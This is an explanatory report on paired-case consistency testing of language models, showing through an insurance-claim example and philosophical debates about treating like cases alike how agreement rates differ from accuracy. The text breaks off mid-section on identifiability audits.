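# Paired-case consistency scores: testing whether a language model applies stable decision rules across related cases

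## What a paired-case consistency test measures

A paired-case consistency test checks whether a language model makes the same decision in similar cases. For each pair, the test author writes two cases that fall under one rule, without mentioning the rule in either, and records whether the model accepts or declines each. The paired-case consistency score, or agreement rate, is the share of pairs with matching decisions. It measures how stable the decisions are, and a separate score is needed to measure whether they are right.

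Suppose a model handles claims for a home insurer, and the test author intends it to accept any loss reported within 30 days of discovery. In the first case, a thief takes a bicycle from a shed while its owner is abroad. The owner discovers the theft on returning 38 days later and files a claim 12 days after that. In the second case, a pipe bursts and floods the cellar of a holiday house. The family discovers the water on its next visit, 38 days later, and files a claim 12 days after that. Both claims are filed 12 days after discovery and 50 days after the event, so the rule requires the insurer to accept both. A model that counts from the event instead, which is an easy mistake, declines both.

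The 30-day rule is the hidden rule of this pair because the author used it to build the cases but didn't point it out in either one. The claims form a same-decision pair, which means their stories differ but the rule gives the same decision on both.

### Running the test

The author writes many such pairs, including some in which the rule requires the insurer to decline both claims. The tester gives the model each case in a separate conversation, with identical instructions, and asks it to answer either "accept" or "decline". The tester then counts the pairs in which the two decisions match. If 16 of 20 pairs match, the agreement rate is 80%.

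Separate conversations matter because earlier cases influence later decisions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request and three past cases, then changed only the decisions recorded on the past cases. On 65 close-call requests, switching those decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, approval of the new request was 26.2 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with past cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside cases that deserved approval.

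A model that had just accepted the bicycle claim could be influenced by both effects when it judged the cellar claim. The earlier decision would pull it towards a match, and the earlier facts would push it away from one. The past cases behind those two figures were near-copies of the request, whereas a flooded cellar and a stolen bicycle are less alike. When Yao and colleagues used past cases modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points, but the effect of the facts was still 22. The contamination would therefore probably be smaller in a paired-case test, but it would still be there.

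### Consistent and right, consistent and wrong

The reference answer is the decision that the test author holds to be correct for a case. Accuracy is the share of single cases on which the model's decision matches the reference answer. For the bicycle and the cellar the reference answer is accept both times, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| Bicycle | Cellar | Do the decisions match? | Correct decisions | Outcome |
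|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | yes | 2 of 2 | both correct |
| decline | decline | yes | 0 of 2 | both wrong |
| accept | decline | no | 1 of 2 | split |
| decline | accept | no | 1 of 2 | split |

The model that counts from the event produces the second row by consistently applying the wrong rule. A split could come from a surface cue, which is a feature of the wording or story that is irrelevant under the hidden rule but may sway the model. Perhaps the model treats a theft as more urgent than a leak.

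Suppose a model gets both cases right in 12 of the 20 pairs, both wrong in 4, and splits the other 4. The both-correct, both-wrong and split rates are 60%, 20% and 20%. The agreement rate is 80%, and accuracy is 28 correct decisions out of 40, or 70%. A second model with 16 pairs both wrong and 4 split has the same agreement rate but an accuracy of 10%.

That second model is an extreme case, but consistent errors are common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several altered versions of each finance question and scored how far the answers agreed across versions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. High-consistency answers were still less likely to be wrong: by their counts, about 6% were, against about 34% of the rest. Most of the errors were in the high-consistency group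 because it was so much larger.

A model can also give matching decisions on every same-decision pair by accepting every claim, whatever the claims contain. Two figures help to detect this. The accept rate is the share of cases the model accepts. Chance agreement is the agreement rate expected from that accept rate if the two decisions in each pair were independent.

Opposite-decision pairs are a more direct remedy. The two cases are closely similar but differ in the feature the hidden rule depends on, so the decision should change. For example, the second case can keep the bicycle, the shed and the 50 days between theft and report, but have the owner return home 9 days after the theft instead of 38. The report now comes 41 days after discovery, so the insurer should decline the claim. The model that accepts every claim fails this pair, and so does the model that counts from the theft, because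 that count is 50 days in both versions.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison in lending, healthcare and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, and the lender requires 680. Adding a harrowing story about housing insecurity should not change the denial, but raising the score to 700 should reverse it. Without the second edit, the test could not distinguish a robust model from one that never changes its answer.

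*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic insurance claims, has 3,405 pairs, each made of a claim file and a variant with some facts changed. It scores agreement and correctness separately. "Invariance" is how often a judgment stays the same when it should, and "Sensitivity" is how often it changes when it should. On the intermediate judgments in a claim, such as what caused the loss, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest Invariance of six models (93.83%) and the lowest Sensitivity (51.83%). GPT-5.6-Sol had lower Invariance (89.68%), but when the judgment should have stayed the same, it got both members of the pair right more often than Qwen3.5-27B (84.67% against 82.28%). Ranking the six models by agreement alone would put Qwen3.5-27B first despite its lower accuracy on these pairs.

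### Where the rule is written

"Hidden" covers two quite different set-ups. In one, the rule is in the model's instructions. The insurer's handbook appears above the claim, with the 30-day clause among a dozen others, and the claim file gives the dates without comment. The prompt omits only the hint that this clause decides the case. The lending and refund experiments above work roughly this way. A split then means that the model failed to apply a text it was given, and the reference answer follows from that text.

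In the other set-up, the instructions ask the model to decide claims fairly but don't mention the 30-day rule, which exists only in the author's notes. A model that counts from the event has broken no instruction, so calling its answer wrong means little more than that it differs from the author's. A split is also harder to interpret, because the model may be following a steady rule of its own under which the two cases differ, such as one that gives flood victims more time than theft victims.

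*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) is an example with no stated rule. It tested eight models on value dilemmas in groups of five variants and reported "Paired Consistency Scores". All five choices matched in 57.4% to 69.2% of the groups, depending on the model. The models were least consistent when the competing values were close together, such as security and universalism. At least three of the five choices matched in every group, but this is true of any five choices between two options.

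### Why anyone scores agreement

Measuring accuracy requires reference answers that people accept. Measuring agreement requires only that the two cases deserve the same decision. Suppose two claims managers disagree about whether the 30 days run from the discovery or from the event. If they run from the discovery, the insurer should accept both the bicycle and the cellar claims, and if they run from the event, it should decline both. A model that accepts one and declines the other has made a mistake on either reading. The managers can establish this without settling their disagreement, although they can't tell which of the two decisions is wrong.

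Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this argument a general form. Their worry was about models that outperform people, where no human can supply the right answers. Software engineers had long had a similar technique, metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs of a program when nobody can verify a single one. Fluri and colleagues set it out with two conditions. P is a relation between inputs that a person can check. Q is a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds between the inputs. A model f is consistent if its own answers always satisfy Q too:

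P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single violation of a consistency rule proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however good or bad the first forecast is. In a same-decision pair, the two claims deserve the same decision, so the model's two decisions should match. Since only two decisions are possible, a split means that exactly one of them is wrong.

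Their experiment on bail was the closest to claims handling. If a suspect was held in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended on release. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which we can recognize as an error without a theory of who should get bail.

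P is a weak point in the argument. It is hard to deny that a longer criminal record is worse, but people can dispute the author's judgment that a bicycle and a cellar deserve the same treatment. The argument also assumes that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it. *SaGE* (2024) extended consistency checks to moral questions because such questions often have no universally agreed answer. If some of them have no right answer, a mismatch on those questions cannot prove an error, though it can still show that the model did not hold to one view across the two situations.

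A model can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. Fluri and colleagues warned against trusting a model because it passes them, and *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) gives an extreme example. It tests small decision models for coherence, for example whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. A dummy that ignores its input and spreads probability evenly over the options scored 89.4, with accuracy at chance.

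*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters with better average consistency scores also tended to forecast more accurately. This correlation is a reason to check consistency when no answers are available, but it doesn't rule out that a model is consistent because it ignores the details of the case.

### Other things called consistency

Researchers also use the word "consistency" for several other measurements. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly accepted definition. The closest concept to paired-case consistency in their survey is "norm inconsistency", where a model applies different norms in similar situations. Three other uses of the word are easier to confuse with the agreement rate.

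The simplest check is to give the model the identical bicycle claim ten times and see whether its decision changes. This report calls this self-agreement. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and average the results over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 scores 0.36 on that task, and one that fails all ten scores a perfect 1. Self-agreement matters to a paired-case test because a model whose decision varies on the bicycle claim alone will produce splits unrelated to cellars.

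A paraphrase test changes the wording of a case but keeps the bicycle, the owner and the dates. A model can pass every such test and still count time differently for thefts and floods, because a paraphrase never turns a theft into a flood. Rabanser and colleagues classify paraphrase as a test of robustness and score it as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The ratio can be 1 even if the agent solves different tasks after the rewording, so it doesn't measure whether the agent's decisions match.

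Readers of published results are most likely to be misled when "consistent" means getting every item in a group right. Johnson and Marasović (2023), who call the term overloaded, study this version in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* In one of their groups, the model must say which of two plant genera has more species and then which has fewer, and it counts as consistent only if both answers are correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, apply a stricter standard to elementary questions in families of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across a whole family and on repeated runs. For a pair of claims, the corresponding figure is the both-correct rate. A model that declines both the bicycle and the cellar claims scores zero on this measure but gets full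 marks on agreement.

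## When two cases share a rule

A tester who treats a split as a fault in the model relies on a short argument:

1. The two cases are alike in every respect that matters to the decision.
2. Like cases call for like decisions.
3. The model decided the two cases differently.
4. So the model is not applying a stable rule.

Lawyers and philosophers have raised serious objections to the steps of this argument, most of them long before language models existed, and some of these objections change what a split decision can show. The argument nonetheless looks persuasive when applied to the stolen bicycle and the flooded cellar. Both owners discovered their loss after 38 days and reported it 12 days later, so a model that accepts one claim and declines the other seems to be deciding at random or on something irrelevant.

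### What makes two cases alike

The bicycle and the cellar differ in many ways, but the argument requires only that they be alike in the ways that matter. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that "treat likes alike" has no content until an outside standard determines which people and treatments are alike, and that the standard then makes the principle superfluous. Steven Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) lays out the steps of this argument before attacking them. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect, because no two people are and the principle would apply to nobody. It also can't mean alike in some respect, because any two people are and everybody would have to be treated the same. It must therefore mean alike under some rule, and anyone who has the rule can apply it to each person without comparing them.

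If the insurer's handbook contains the 30-day clause, a grader can find every error by checking each decision, the bicycle and the cellar, against the clause, without comparing the two.

The comparison is more useful when the rule is in doubt. The two claims managers who disagree about whether the 30 days run from the discovery or from the event can still see that the claims stand or fall together. They are judging likeness relative to a set of candidate rules. Call the set R, and write r(a) for the decision that rule r gives on case a. Then:

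a and b are alike relative to R if r(a) = r(b) for every rule r in R.

If R contains the two managers' readings, the bicycle and the cellar are alike. If R contained every conceivable rule, no two cases would be alike, because some rule would treat them differently. So Westen is right that the stories alone can't establish that two cases are alike, and the test author has to choose R. But the author doesn't have to know which rule in R is correct, and a split shows that no rule in R fits both of the model's decisions.

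Burton objects to Westen that applying a rule also requires comparing cases. He imagines one state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy and another that makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor, and asks whether the constitutional guarantee of free speech protects either act. Both acts express a political opinion in some respect, and both harm the governor's interests. The words "freedom of speech" don't determine which resemblance counts, and Burton thinks the answers are obvious only because we compare each act with a clear case. Hanging an effigy is more like giving a speech against the governor, and hanging the governor is more like murdering one's spouse.

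The insurer's clause has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a neighbour sees water under the cellar door and leaves a voicemail, which the owner hears three weeks later. To date the discovery of the loss, a claims handler would have to decide whether an unheard message is more like opening the cellar door or knowing nothing. The test author therefore still has to judge likeness when the rule is written down, but only for a few words such as "discovery". Stories in which those words clearly apply, like the bicycle and the cellar, avoid most of this difficulty.

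### A rule's text and its purpose

People can agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about which cases it treats alike, because a rule has a purpose as well as a text. For example, an apartment might ban shoes to keep the floor clean. Wearing dirty boots violates both the text and the purpose of the ban, and walking in with clean bare feet violates neither. Wearing brand-new shoes violates only the text, while walking in with filthy bare feet violates only the purpose.

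The dirty boots and the new shoes are a same-decision pair if we go by the rule's text, but an opposite-decision pair if we go by its purpose. On the second reading, a model that excuses the new shoes is right to treat the two cases differently.

A model could likewise have a reason to decide the bicycle and cellar claims differently. Suppose the insurer wrote the 30-day clause so that an assessor could examine the evidence while it was fresh. After 50 days, an assessor can still examine a burst pipe, but an empty shed offers very little evidence. A model that reasons from the clause's purpose might accept the cellar claim and decline the bicycle claim. It would be wrong under the clause as written, but its decisions would not be arbitrary.

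Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories of this kind to study how 13 models apply rules. Their first experiment compared 115 people with four models, each run 240 times. Each person or model run judged 16 stories, which covered four rules (on dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals) and, for each rule, the four combinations of violating or not violating its text and its purpose. Some judged stories published by earlier researchers, and the rest judged matching stories that Nunes and colleagues had newly written, which could not have been in the models' training data. In one published restaurant story, for example, a customer brings a naughty pet monkey, which violates the purpose of the dog ban but not its text. The new version replaces the monkey with a squawking parrot.

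Text and purpose both influenced the judgments of the people and all four models, so a rule based on only one of them would not describe their behaviour well.

Nunes and colleagues considered the old and new stories perfectly matched, and registered in advance a prediction that people would rely on text and purpose to the same degree in both sets. The prediction was wrong. Among people, violating the text changed ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new ones. That difference is small, but all four models shifted in the same direction, by more than chance would explain. The models also gave purpose more weight in the new stories. The researchers could not say what in the new stories made the wording of the rule matter less. If careful researchers can miss a difference that both people and models respond to, some splits in a paired-case test will come from unnoticed differences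 between the paired cases.

The later experiments tested whether the balance between text and purpose is stable. Text and purpose kept their effects in all four of the newer models tested when the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) changed and when the rating scale was reversed. A remark about time was more disruptive. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The models produced a single number in both conditions, so they had no more time to think in one than in the other. The remark did not change the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged that cases violating only the text broke the rule 54% of the time under the 4-second reminder and 70% under the 15-second one. The remark had some effect on all four models in a newer group of smaller models.

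These figures are averages over many runs, so they don't show how often a model would split any particular pair. They do suggest that splits are likely when text and purpose conflict, because only then can a small change in the weight a model gives them reverse its decision.

### Features that count both ways

Moral particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, poses a more general problem. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, bases it on the holism of reasons, the idea that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of an object that looks red. Its appearance is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason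 to believe that the object is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

The 38-day absence is common to both insurance claims, but it could help one and hurt the other. In the bicycle claim, it excuses the owner, who could not have noticed the theft sooner. In the cellar claim, a claims manager might count it against the family, because someone who leaves a house empty for weeks ought to turn the water off.

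Holism is compatible with the principle that like cases call for like decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, philosophers with opposed views of morality typically accept supervenience, the thesis that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. If the insurer ought to accept one claim and decline the other, some non-moral difference between the claims must account for it. But holism makes it harder to establish that two cases are alike. An author can't do so by listing shared features, since any remaining difference might reverse the significance of a shared one.

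Roger Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Perhaps the absence mattered only because it bore on whether the owners had taken reasonable care. Reasonable care counts in the claimant's favour in both stories, so a rule stated in those terms would avoid the objection. Reasonable care is harder to establish than a date, though, because people have to argue about it rather than read it off a claim form.

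An insurer can also avoid the problem by stipulating what decides a claim. Dancy's entry distinguishes absolute principles, which settle what to do, from contributory ones, which only identify something that counts for or against. The 30-day clause is absolute. If the handbook makes the date of discovery decisive, the significance of an absence can vary from case to case without affecting the decision. Holism is a much stronger objection to tests that ask a model for its moral judgment without giving it a rule.

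Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) questions a method that both philosophers and people who write paired cases use. They describe two cases that differ in one factor, find that the verdicts match, and conclude that the factor makes no difference in general. James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting die. In one of his cases, a man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the other, a man with the same plan finds the boy already drowning and watches. Both men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

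The inference depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls the Additive Assumption, that the overall verdict is the sum of the effects of the individual factors. One objection is that someone else can write a pair that also differs only in killing and letting die, but in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs are good evidence, they prove contradictory conclusions. Another objection is that the factors need not combine by addition, and might multiply, for instance. The knife and fork in *The Significance of Value Additivity* are an everyday example of value that isn't additive, because they are very useful together but of limited use apart.

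For example, suppose a model calculates a doubt score for each claim by multiplying the value of the loss, in hundreds of pounds, by the number of missing documents, and declines the claim if the score is 10 or more. With no documents missing, claims for a £200 bicycle and a £900 bicycle both score 0, so the model accepts both. With two documents missing, they score 4 and 18, so the model accepts only the claim for the cheaper bicycle. Someone who saw only the first pair of decisions could not tell that value affects the model's decisions.

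With accept-or-decline answers, the inference would still be invalid if the model added the two numbers. The fully documented bicycles would score 2 and 9, which are both below 10, and the others would score 4 and 11. The extra value would add 7 points in both pairs but change the decision only where it raises the score from 4 to 11.

Kagan's argument is a problem for an author who checks one theft claim against one flood claim, then produces a hundred more pairs from the same template with new dates and sums. The difference between theft and flood may be irrelevant at 12 days and £200 but relevant at 29 days and £9,000. A single well-made pair avoids this problem because the difference needs to be irrelevant only to its two claims.

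### When values conflict

The objections so far have left the principle of like decisions more or less intact. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to be careful when interpreting conflicts between ethical or political judgments. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things are connected in a web and lies don't fit into it. Queloz accepts this for a subject like geography, where truths fit together because they describe a single landscape. Paris is west of Prague, so Prague is east of Paris, and someone who affirms one and denies the other has made a mistake.

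Value pluralists doubt that normative truths, or truths about what is valuable or what ought to be done, fit together like this. They hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict by their nature, and that no common measure or ranking settles every conflict. For example, truthfulness may require an act that kindness forbids. On this view both demands are real, and the overridden one still leaves regret, or a reason to apologize or make amends. Queloz concludes that a conflict between two beliefs is normally evidence of error where truth is systematic, but not necessarily where it isn't. He therefore criticizes a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency, since the filter would misrepresent moral truths if those truths conflict.

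This weakens Fluri and colleagues' argument for consistency checks, which assumes that a certain relation must hold between the true answers. Suppose a model without a handbook accepts a late claim from a grieving widower out of mercy and declines one from a landlord out of fairness to other customers. The mismatch doesn't prove that either judgment was mistaken. The model may have responded to two real values and given more weight to a different one in each case.

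Pluralism is contested, though. Utilitarians reject it because they measure every value by its contribution to utility, and Kantians deny that moral duties truly conflict. Queloz's argument is also mainly about values that conflict within one decision, so it doesn't establish that a model may decide two claims differently when the same values are at stake to the same degree in both.

The closest thing to such a permission comes from an idea Queloz takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as with careers in philosophy and consulting. A person can then reasonably choose either one. If accepting and declining were on a par for both the bicycle claim and the cellar claim, a model that accepted one claim and declined the other would have made no error about either.

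The debate about Westen helps explain why the family with the flooded cellar would still have a complaint. In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), Westen continued to deny that equality has any normative content of its own. Christopher Peters agrees that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, but finds another principle that is not, which holds that treating one person in a certain way is itself a reason to treat an equal the same way. On this principle, having paid for the bicycle would give the insurer a reason to pay for the cellar, even if it could reasonably have declined both claims. A model that handles the claims in separate conversations cannot act on this reason, because it doesn't know what it decided before. An insurer that wants uniform decisions in such cases has to put a tie-breaking rule in the model's instructions.

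### From a split to "no stable rule"

Different answers to two cases are weak evidence that a model treats them differently, because one answer to each case is a small sample of its behaviour. A model that accepts each claim nine times in ten, at random, will split the pair 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even though it treats the two claims identically. A split can also occur when a model applies the 30-day rule faithfully to a date it has misread. The claimant may still get the wrong decision, but the fix is different because the error is in the model's reading of the date.

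Even if neither of these happened, the model may have a stable rule that makes finer distinctions than the author's. Dancy's entry gives the example that it is inconsistent to apply "don't lie" to friends but not to strangers, yet someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can consistently lie to strangers. A model might count from the date of discovery for thefts and from the date of the event for floods. Given ten theft-and-flood pairs with the dates of the running example, it would accept all ten thefts and decline all ten floods. Its agreement rate would be 0% even though its decisions were completely regular, while a model that tossed a coin for every claim would score about 50%.

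The direction of the splits helps to tell these models apart, because the model with the finer rule always favours the theft, while the model that flips a coin favours each side about equally often. An insurer may have good reason to forbid the finer rule, so finding one doesn't excuse the model. Dancy notes that moral principles must meet other requirements besides consistency, and that "don't lie to your friends" may fail the requirement of impartiality.

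If a rule could draw any distinction, no set of decisions would ever count against a model, because the "rule" could simply list them, such as "accept the bicycle" and "decline the cellar". Philosophers face the same problem with supervenience, which seems to guarantee some true generalization linking full descriptions of cases to moral verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the particularism debate generally refuse to call such generalizations principles, because they are enormous lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and explain nothing. A tester can reject a list of past decisions on the same grounds, but not a rule that separates thefts from floods, which is short and might explain a great deal. A reliable split therefore shows that the model is not correctly applying any of the rules in R, the set under which the author judged the cases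 alike, but the model may still be applying a stable rule outside R.

Matching decisions raise the opposite problem, because any finite set of them fits many rules. Compare the 30-day rule with an odd rival that accepts a claim only if the owner took less time to report the loss than to discover it:

| Claim | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to report | 30-day rule | Rival rule |
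|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen bicycle | 38 | 12 | accept | accept |
| Flooded cellar | 38 | 12 | accept | accept |
| Stolen bicycle, owner back sooner | 9 | 41 | decline | decline |
| Kitchen fire | 0 | 5 | accept | decline |

The first three claims make up the same-decision pair and the opposite-decision pair from the running example. A model that follows the rival rule passes both pairs, but it then declines a claim for a kitchen fire that the owner noticed at once and reported within the week.

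Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates that we can project onto new cases and predicates that we can't. We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition uses "green" and "blue", since we can define "green" just as easily using "grue" and "bleen", a partner word that swaps the two colours.

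Saul Kripke raised a related doubt about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past sums all fit both ordinary addition and "quaddition", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When the person comes to 68 + 57, Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about them makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what they meant by "plus". Past answers can't settle this because they fit both rules. Similarly, a model that counted from the discovery for claims below £10,000 and from the event for larger ones would pass any test made up of small claims.

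Testers can make progress without answering Kripke's sceptic. They can list rules the model might have learned, such as counting from the event, favouring thefts or switching at a certain sum, and write cases for which those rules give different answers. The kitchen fire case eliminates the rival rule in the table. Other cases can eliminate other rivals, if testers think of them.

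## How the pairs are built

To test the 30-day rule, an author must first write it precisely enough that two people would apply it the same way. For example, it should be clear whether a claim posted on day 30 is on time if it arrives on day 32. The author then lists the features that should not affect the decision, such as what the owner lost, how much it was worth, how long the loss went unnoticed and how the claimant writes. A same-decision pair varies some of these features but keeps the deciding feature fixed. In the running example, the deciding feature is the time between discovery and report, which stays at 12 days.

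The ignored features also need to vary independently. If every theft claim in a test is small and every flood claim is large, a model biased against large claims will split the same pairs as a model biased against flood claims.

Automatic checks can catch some imbalances. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse requests from biology researchers. It contains 47 sets of three requests. Each set poses the same design task for a human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein from a toxin or a still more tightly controlled organism. The three groups of requests did not differ detectably in length, and no technical keyword appeared in only one group. But checks on whole groups can miss differences within a set. In the set printed in the paper, the request about a human protein specifies low-nanomolar binding and names ESMFold as the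 software, while the request about a bacterial toxin specifies sub-nanomolar binding and names RoseTTAFold. If a model helps with the first and refuses the second, the toxin is the likely reason, but the difference in binding strength or software could also explain the refusal.

### Checking the intended decision

People who write cases are poor judges of them because they know which decision they intended. The remedy is to give other people the rule and one claim at a time, without the other claim in the pair or the intended decision, and to keep a pair only if they reach the intended decision on both claims.

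Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* how many cases such a check can remove. They tested whether LLM judges, which are language models that grade text, notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model edited the claims and a model from a different family screened the edits. Three people then labelled 478 edited claims without knowing which version was the edit or what the edit was meant to do. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

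Most of the failed harmless edits made a sentence longer. The model had padded claims with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add something that isn't in the evidence. In a first batch of 46 such edits, a majority of readers judged that the claim had changed in 67% of them. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. An author who adds detail to the cellar claim could easily make the same mistake. For example, "The family rang as soon as they could" sounds like padding but adds the fact that the family acted promptly.

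Some checks are less strict. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), three reviewers rated 420 French test items with small spelling-level changes, with the original item and its reference answer in front of them. All three agreed on 98% of the items. Showing them the answer is reasonable when the question is whether a misspelling has damaged the task, but a reader who knows that the insurer should accept the cellar claim may overlook a reason to decline it. *DecisionRobust* (2026) uses two outside language models instead of people, and for most kinds of edit both must reach the reference answer without seeing it. This is cheaper, but the models may miss the same problems, which is why Chen and colleagues left the final decision to people.

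### Four kinds of second case

Once the author has the bicycle claim, there are four main ways to write its partner:

| Second case | What changes | Decision under the rule | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | the sentences, but no facts | same | the wording sways the model |
| Irrelevant edit | one fact the rule ignores, such as the bicycle's colour | same | that fact sways the model |
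| New story | nearly everything except the deciding feature | same | the model doesn't apply the rule across different kinds of case |
| Opposite-decision case | the deciding feature | different | the model overlooks that feature |

Rewordings are the least interesting test of a rule, but they provide a baseline for the others. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from models. The effects were larger than that of rewording in only 5 of 120 statistical tests.

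Larger rewordings can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed words from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. An irrelevant one-word edit therefore needs a baseline of one-word rewordings. For a new story, which replaces almost every word, a fair baseline would be a complete retelling of the bicycle claim with the same facts. But a rewording can also alter the meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge about medical notes. The baseline is then too high, and a real effect can go unnoticed.

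When an irrelevant edit changes the model's decision, the edit is the likely cause. A new story leaves dozens of possible causes, but it is the only one of the three same-decision comparisons that tests whether the model recognizes the rule in unfamiliar circumstances. An author can combine these strengths by turning one story into the other in steps. If the model decides the bicycle and cellar cases differently, the author can move the bicycle to the holiday house, then change the owner to a family, then replace the theft with a flood, and see which step reverses the decision.

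Opposite-decision cases work best when the edit is very small. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. Each faulty answer had a partner with the same question and answer but a date before the replacement, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, one mid-sized open model objected to almost every citation of an old standard, whatever the date. It caught the faults, so only the partner cases showed that it wasn't comparing dates.

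A judge that does well on the harmless edits may still do poorly on the others. Chen and colleagues proved that neither score limits the other. On average, the seven judges they tested kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

### Which policies a set of cases can separate

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, offer a way to check a test design before running any model. The tester lists the policies that a model might be following, where a policy is a complete recipe for answering, and marks the ones that have the property of interest. The tester then works out what each policy would answer to every question in the test. Write τ(h) = 1 if policy h has the property and τ(h) = 0 if it doesn't, and let O be the set of observations that the test collects. The test can identify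 the property if and only if, for every two policies h and h′ on the list:

τ(h) ≠ τ(h′) ⇒ h(o) ≠ h′(o) for at least one observation o in O

For any two policies, one with the property and one without, the test must include at least one question that they answer differently. If two such policies give the same answers to every question, any score computed from those answers is the same for both, so it is wrong about one of them. If every such pair differs on some question, each pattern of answers can come either only from policies with the property or only from policies without it, and the tester can tell which. A test that fails this condition needs a different kind of question, because adding more of the same kind won't fix it.

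Luo and colleagues applied this check, which they call an identifiability audit, to small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A program called a solver derives the reference answer from the facts and rules. Each puzzle has an original version, a "target" version with an edit that changes the right answer, and a "sham" version with an edit that doesn't. The model answers A, B or C, and there are six ways to assign these letters to the three answers. The tester can either have the model write its letter or compare the probabilities it gives to the three options. Each puzzle therefore allows 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 observations.

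They simulated seven policies:

- The ideal policy answers every version correctly, however the tester assigns the letters or collects the answer.
- One policy repeats its original answer after every edit.
- One changes its answer after every edit.
- One always picks the same letter.
- One follows the edits only under some assignments of letters.
- Two succeed under one way of collecting the answer and fail under the other.

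On the original puzzles, with one assignment of letters and one way of collecting answers, all seven look identical. Each kind of observation that Luo and colleagues added separated more of them:

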